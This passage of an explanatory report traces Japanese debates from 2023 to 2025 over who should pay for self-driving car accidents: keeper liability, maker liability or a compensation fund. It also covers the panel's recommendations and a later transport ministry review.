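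Kozuka finds no sign in the guidelines that Japan's choices reflect the love of robots often attributed to the Japanese. He leaves open whether that love is real or a myth, and concludes that the drafters thought it irrelevant to rules for research and development. Stressing Japanese culture would also have done little to persuade other countries to adopt the guidelines.

Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, gives culture a larger role, arguing that it has influenced Japan's preference for non-binding rules. The two views are compatible if the relevant culture is business culture. Global Relay's *How global companies can contend with Japan and EU AI guidance*, in its summary of Ichikawa's report, mentions a view of AI as a tool for efficiency and social good, and companies' habit of following non-binding norms in close cooperation with the government. That habit also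 makes state-induced self-regulation workable, regardless of how people feel about robots.

Japan's AI Act of May 2025 largely fits Kozuka's account. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, the act makes the national government the "control tower" for AI policy and sets out the responsibilities of those involved, but avoids direct penalties. Accidents still fall under the existing liability rules. A framework law like this does not rule out special liability rules later. Japan passed a basic law on space in 2008 and made launch operators strictly liable in 2016.

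## Who should pay for accidents when no one is driving

Keeper liability lets a person injured by a driverless car claim from its keeper, who may have done nothing to cause the accident. In November 2023 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for faster work on rules for self-driving cars, and a month later the Digital Agency set up the panel that Kozuka chaired. Its members included specialists in civil, criminal and administrative law, practising lawyers, engineers, and representatives of insurers and carmakers. They wanted rules that would get safe self-driving cars onto the road and still ensure full compensation for victims.

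They could build on a transport ministry study group's 2018 decision to retain keeper liability for vehicles up to Level 4 for the time being. According to the ministry's *Interim Report of the Automated Driving Working Group* (2025), the group reasoned that owners and transport companies still control these vehicles and benefit from them, and that the existing system gets money to victims quickly. It also wanted insurers that had paid victims to have an effective way to recover the money from makers at fault.

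### Goto's three options

On 29 March 2024 Gen Goto, a law professor on the panel, presented three ways to share the cost of accidents. His reasoning is in the Digital Agency's minutes of the panel's fourth meeting (2024).

1. The maker is liable unless it proves that the car had no defect. The keeper is liable only for negligence, or not at all.
2. Neither the keeper nor the maker is liable if the car met set safety standards. A public fund, paid for by makers, compensates victims, and regulators keep the cars safe.
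3. The keeper pays first, as now, and the keeper or its insurer then has recourse against the maker under the Product Liability Act.

Goto judged each option by how well it would prevent accidents and compensate victims. He assumed a car at Level 4 or above whose owner had maintained it and installed every update, so that the problem lay in the car. Besides Fujita's rare accidents that a human would have avoided, he considered accidents caused by a programmer entering a wrong value or missing a bug, or by the system learning to do something nobody expected.

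The first option gives makers the strongest reason to prevent accidents, because they have the most control over a car's safety and would bear the cost of its failures. Under the second, prevention depends on the regulator's standards. Lax standards would not prevent enough accidents, while very strict ones could delay the technology. Goto also doubted that makers could do much with a guideline merely to avoid causing accidents, and wanted something closer to numerical targets. The third option depends on how well recourse works, although this matters less if a robotaxi operator and the maker belong to the same corporate group.

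The third option protects victims broadly because keepers already have insurance. Goto expected the first to protect them about as well, since makers would presumably insure themselves, but a maker may be better able than a keeper to prove that a car had no defect. The fund worried him most because such funds usually cap their payments, and he feared that lower compensation would make the public less willing to accept self-driving cars.

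### One death and one damaged building

According to figures Goto gave in March 2024, compulsory insurance pays up to 30 million yen for a death. About 75% of keepers also have voluntary insurance against injuring others, or 88.7% including mutual-aid schemes. Of this cover, 99.6% is unlimited. Compulsory insurance excludes property damage, but voluntary cover for it is about as common, and 96.2% of that cover is unlimited.

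Suppose the delivery company's van kills the pedestrian and does 10 million yen of damage to the shop. The pedestrian's family is entitled to 80 million yen. The van met the safety standards but was still defective, and the company was not negligent.

| Option | The family's 80 million yen | The shopkeeper's 10 million yen |
|---|---|---|
| Maker liable unless it proves there was no defect | The maker pays it all | The maker pays it all, if the new rule extends to property |
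| No liability if the car met the standards | The fund pays up to its cap. At 40 million yen, the figure Goto recalled for vaccine deaths, the family goes without the other 40 million | The shopkeeper relies on fire insurance, unless the fund covers property |
| Keeper pays first | Compulsory insurance pays 30 million yen and the company's unlimited voluntary policy pays 50 million | The maker pays if the shopkeeper can prove the defect. Otherwise the shopkeeper relies on fire insurance |

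Under the third option, the insurers can then try to recover the 80 million yen from the maker. If they succeed, the maker bears the same cost as under the first option. If they fail or do not try, the insurers and their customers bear the loss, and the maker has less reason to fix the defect.

The family is also worse off if the company has only compulsory insurance, because they must then collect 50 million yen from the company itself. By Goto's figures, about 11% of keepers have no voluntary insurance. He suggested the law could require driverless taxi and bus companies to carry unlimited insurance for injury and property damage.

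Goto was less concerned about the shop. Traffic accidents mostly damage other cars and roadside buildings, which their owners are likely to have insured. Pedestrians, by contrast, can hardly be expected to buy insurance in case a car hits them.

### Objections from insurers, victims and carmakers

Yokota, who spoke for the insurance industry, preferred the third option. Insurers now negotiate settlements on their customers' behalf, and he thought victims would have to do more themselves if they had to claim from makers. Arguments over whether a car had a defect could also delay payment. A fund would need someone to assess losses, decide whether to pay less to victims who were partly to blame, and set each maker's contribution. Yokota also mentioned an add-on that insurers already sell, which pays victims even when the policyholder is not liable. This add-on might help the shopkeeper without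 any change in the law.

Takahashi, a lawyer who represents victims, agreed that the third option was the most effective way to compensate victims, though he thought keepers might resent being sued over a car they were not controlling. He objected to the fund because of his experience campaigning for better state compensation for crime victims. Officials had asked why crime victims should receive full compensation from the budget when people born with disabilities and victims of natural disasters did not. He expected the same question about victims of self-driving cars, and feared that a fund would pay little more than condolence money.

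The first option might not compensate victims quickly either. Norihito Sato, a lawyer who had worked on the 2018 report as a civil servant, pointed out that some carmakers have no product liability insurance and might fight every claim to the end. He wanted to retain keeper liability and amend product liability law to make recourse easier. Ochiai, another member, leaned towards the first option. He worried that stretching the idea of control to cover people who merely own a self-driving car would set a bad precedent for other kinds of AI.

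Hatano, of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, questioned why carmakers were part of a discussion of keeper liability. At Level 4, the business with the permit takes the driver's place, so it controls the vehicle and benefits from it much as keepers always have. He also disputed that defects would be harder to prove. Level 3 cars must record data while the system is driving, and owners can obtain that data, so there may be more evidence than after an ordinary crash.

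Data helps only if someone finds the claim worth pursuing. Inatani, who had pressed the panel to think about companies' incentives, warned at its fifth meeting that an insurer may sensibly give up on recourse when the evidence costs too much to collect (Digital Agency minutes, 2024). He expected more trouble with foreign technology companies, which may have no working relationship with Japanese insurers.

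At the same meeting, Hiroki Harada, a professor of administrative law at Kyoto University, proposed a different kind of fund for accidents whose cause is hard to attribute to anyone. Users would contribute because they benefit from the cars every day, makers because they profit from them and create the risk, and the state because it is responsible for roads and safety regulation. Victims would receive as much as they do now. Investigators would still look for the cause of each accident, but their findings would only change the groups' shares for the following year, and a maker with a poor safety rating would pay more.

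This design addresses both of Goto's worries about a fund, since it keeps compensation at its present level and gives makers a financial reason to improve. Harada himself thought it unlikely to happen. Nakahara, a civil law specialist, had asked in March why self-driving cars should have their own fund when AI will make fault hard to prove in many other fields, and that question remains open under this design.

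### Kozuka's summing-up

Kozuka closed the March discussion with the points he considered important but did not choose an option. He thinks liability matters chiefly because of whose behaviour it changes. Whether or not the rule requires fault, he wanted it to give makers a strong incentive to improve their cars and prevent further accidents.

Keepers of ordinary cars could usually do something to reduce accidents even when someone else was driving, so it made sense to use liability to influence their behaviour too. Kozuka thought this might still be true of a company that runs driverless taxis, since it can, for instance, keep its cars off the road in heavy snow. He doubted that it was true of the private owner of a Level 5 car, who may be in an accident before knowing what to do, and questioned whether there is any point in making people liable simply because they own the car.

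He weighed this against the needs of victims. Japan's system for traffic accidents is more than a set of liability rules, he said, because insurers play a very large part in it and have built up expertise in compensating people. Anyone drafting a new rule would have to consider what happens to that expertise.

Kozuka also suggested, as Goto had not, that the choice between liability for makers, liability for keepers and a fund could make people less willing to buy their own cars. Hatano had asked the panel to be clearer about its premises. Kozuka replied that the larger question was how each system would create and change those premises, and which system would be best for society. For example, if liability led people to use robotaxis instead of buying Level 5 cars, the case of the private owner, which troubled him, would become less common.

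### Who has to prove what

In April Takahashi suggested that victims should no longer have to prove a defect, while insurers seeking recourse still would. Kozuka, the chair, responded as an ordinary member because no other civil liability specialist was present. He did not think a court system could work if makers and others involved had to prove who was to blame every time an accident caused damage. The legal burden of proof would probably stay with the claimant. An insurer seeking recourse also brings a tort claim, because it takes over the victim's rights.

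He wanted to improve the procedures around the burden of proof, such as how the parties produce evidence and identify the issues, so that claims do not become too difficult to bring. He thought the 2018 decision was adequate for now and left the future of keeper liability for the medium to long term. This is the nearest he came to taking sides on Goto's options. His position counts against the first, which depends on reversing the burden of proof, and is compatible with the third if insurers can get the evidence they need.

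The panel returned to the subject on 23 May, when it discussed its draft report. Takahashi said that when an employee injures someone while driving a company car, the victim sues the employee for negligence and the company as keeper. In theory the victim must prove the employee's negligence, but in practice, he said, courts apply the reasoning of keeper liability to both defendants and find both liable. He feared that the draft's emphasis on Article 709 would make the burden of proof important again and make people afraid to walk outside. He firmly opposed any review of Level 5 cars that might require victims to prove fault.

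Kozuka replied that he read the draft as neutral. The 2018 decision applied only up to Level 4 and only for the time being, so the question needed further study. He took Takahashi's comments as a view on the direction that study should take. He did not promise that victims would keep their present advantage. According to the Digital Agency's minutes of the sixth meeting (2024), he later wondered whether the courts' flexible practice could continue once legal rules were put into a form that machines can process.

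### What the panel recommended

The panel adopted none of Goto's options outright. In its final report of 31 May 2024, it left further study of a fund to academics and asked the government to re-examine keeper liability at Levels 3 and 4 before robotaxis arrived, which it expected in early 2026. The draft report had set a 2025 deadline for this review. The review for private Level 5 cars could wait longer. Some members thought it wrong to hold owners liable when they had no control over the driving, while others saw no need to treat them differently from owners today.

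The panel did expect courts to be more likely to find no defect and no negligence in design or manufacture if a car performed as safety standards require. That amounts to a partial safe harbour, much weaker than the immunity in Goto's second option. Courts could still consider other matters, such as industry practice, so a maker that only just met the standards might be liable if its competitors routinely did better. Even so, some members feared that makers would have too little reason to invest in safety beyond the required level.

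If the car fell short of the standards, the ordinary rules would apply. A claimant suing for negligence would have to show that a car meeting the standards would have avoided the accident. One proposal would have required the manufacturer to disprove this, since manufacturers hold most of the information, but the panel did not adopt it. The panel called for a study of product liability in general, including liability for faults in software and updates, and asked the government to reconsider whether property damage needs the same protection as injury.

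The panel gave more attention to accident investigation. A committee at the Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis, a private foundation, already investigated accidents involving self-driving cars. It had completed one inquiry, but could not interview everyone involved because it had no power to compel them. The panel proposed requiring makers to cooperate as a condition of approval. In the longer term, it wanted an independent body similar to the Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigates air, rail and sea accidents separately from any attempt to assign blame.

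Members disagreed about how much power such a body should have. Kozuka drew on his experience as a member of the Consumer Safety Investigation Commission, which has compulsory powers but did not use them in its first ten years, relying instead on voluntary cooperation. He offered this as one way to strike a balance.

### The review of 2025

The transport ministry set up a new study group on keeper liability, which first met in October 2024 with Fujita as chair. Kozuka had told the panel in May that some kind of follow-up would be necessary, but he is not listed as a member of the study group, the ministry's wider working group on automated driving, or its group on safety standards.

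Fujita's group reported on 30 April 2025. It found that nothing had changed enough since 2018 to justify a different rule for vehicles up to Level 4, and then worked out who the keeper of a robotaxi is:

- The passenger is not the keeper, even if the car has a stop button, because pressing it only asks the system to stop.
- The transport company is the keeper, even if it pays a specialist firm to run the driving system.
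- The specialist firm is normally not a keeper, for much the same reason that a taxi driver employed by a company is not. It could become one by using the car for its own purposes without permission.

The same reasoning applies to freight carriers. If the delivery company is one, it is the keeper of its van, and the pedestrian's family can claim from it without investigating its contracts. The group considered this important because victims should be able to tell easily who is liable.

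The group also made the keeper's defence harder to use. A transport company must supervise the specialist firm's updates, repairs and checks on the remote monitoring equipment, and it cannot escape liability if that firm was careless. A car should also stay safe if it loses its connection or receives wrong data from outside, and a car that doesn't may have a structural defect even if it meets the safety standards.

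These conclusions cover the case in which Kozuka thought keeper liability might still make sense. The group left out private Level 4 and Level 5 cars because neither was yet in use. Kozuka doubted that keeper liability made sense for private Level 5 cars.

In its report a month later, the wider working group supported investigations by a body like the Japan Transport Safety Board. These would cover accidents at Level 3 and above, including those involving private cars, that killed or seriously injured someone or could have done so. Unlike the existing committee, the board can demand reports and evidence.

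There had been less progress on recourse. Seven years after the 2018 group asked for a system to make it effective, carmakers and insurers were still setting up a scheme to share data from Level 3 cars. Fujita's group said Level 4 cars would need one too.
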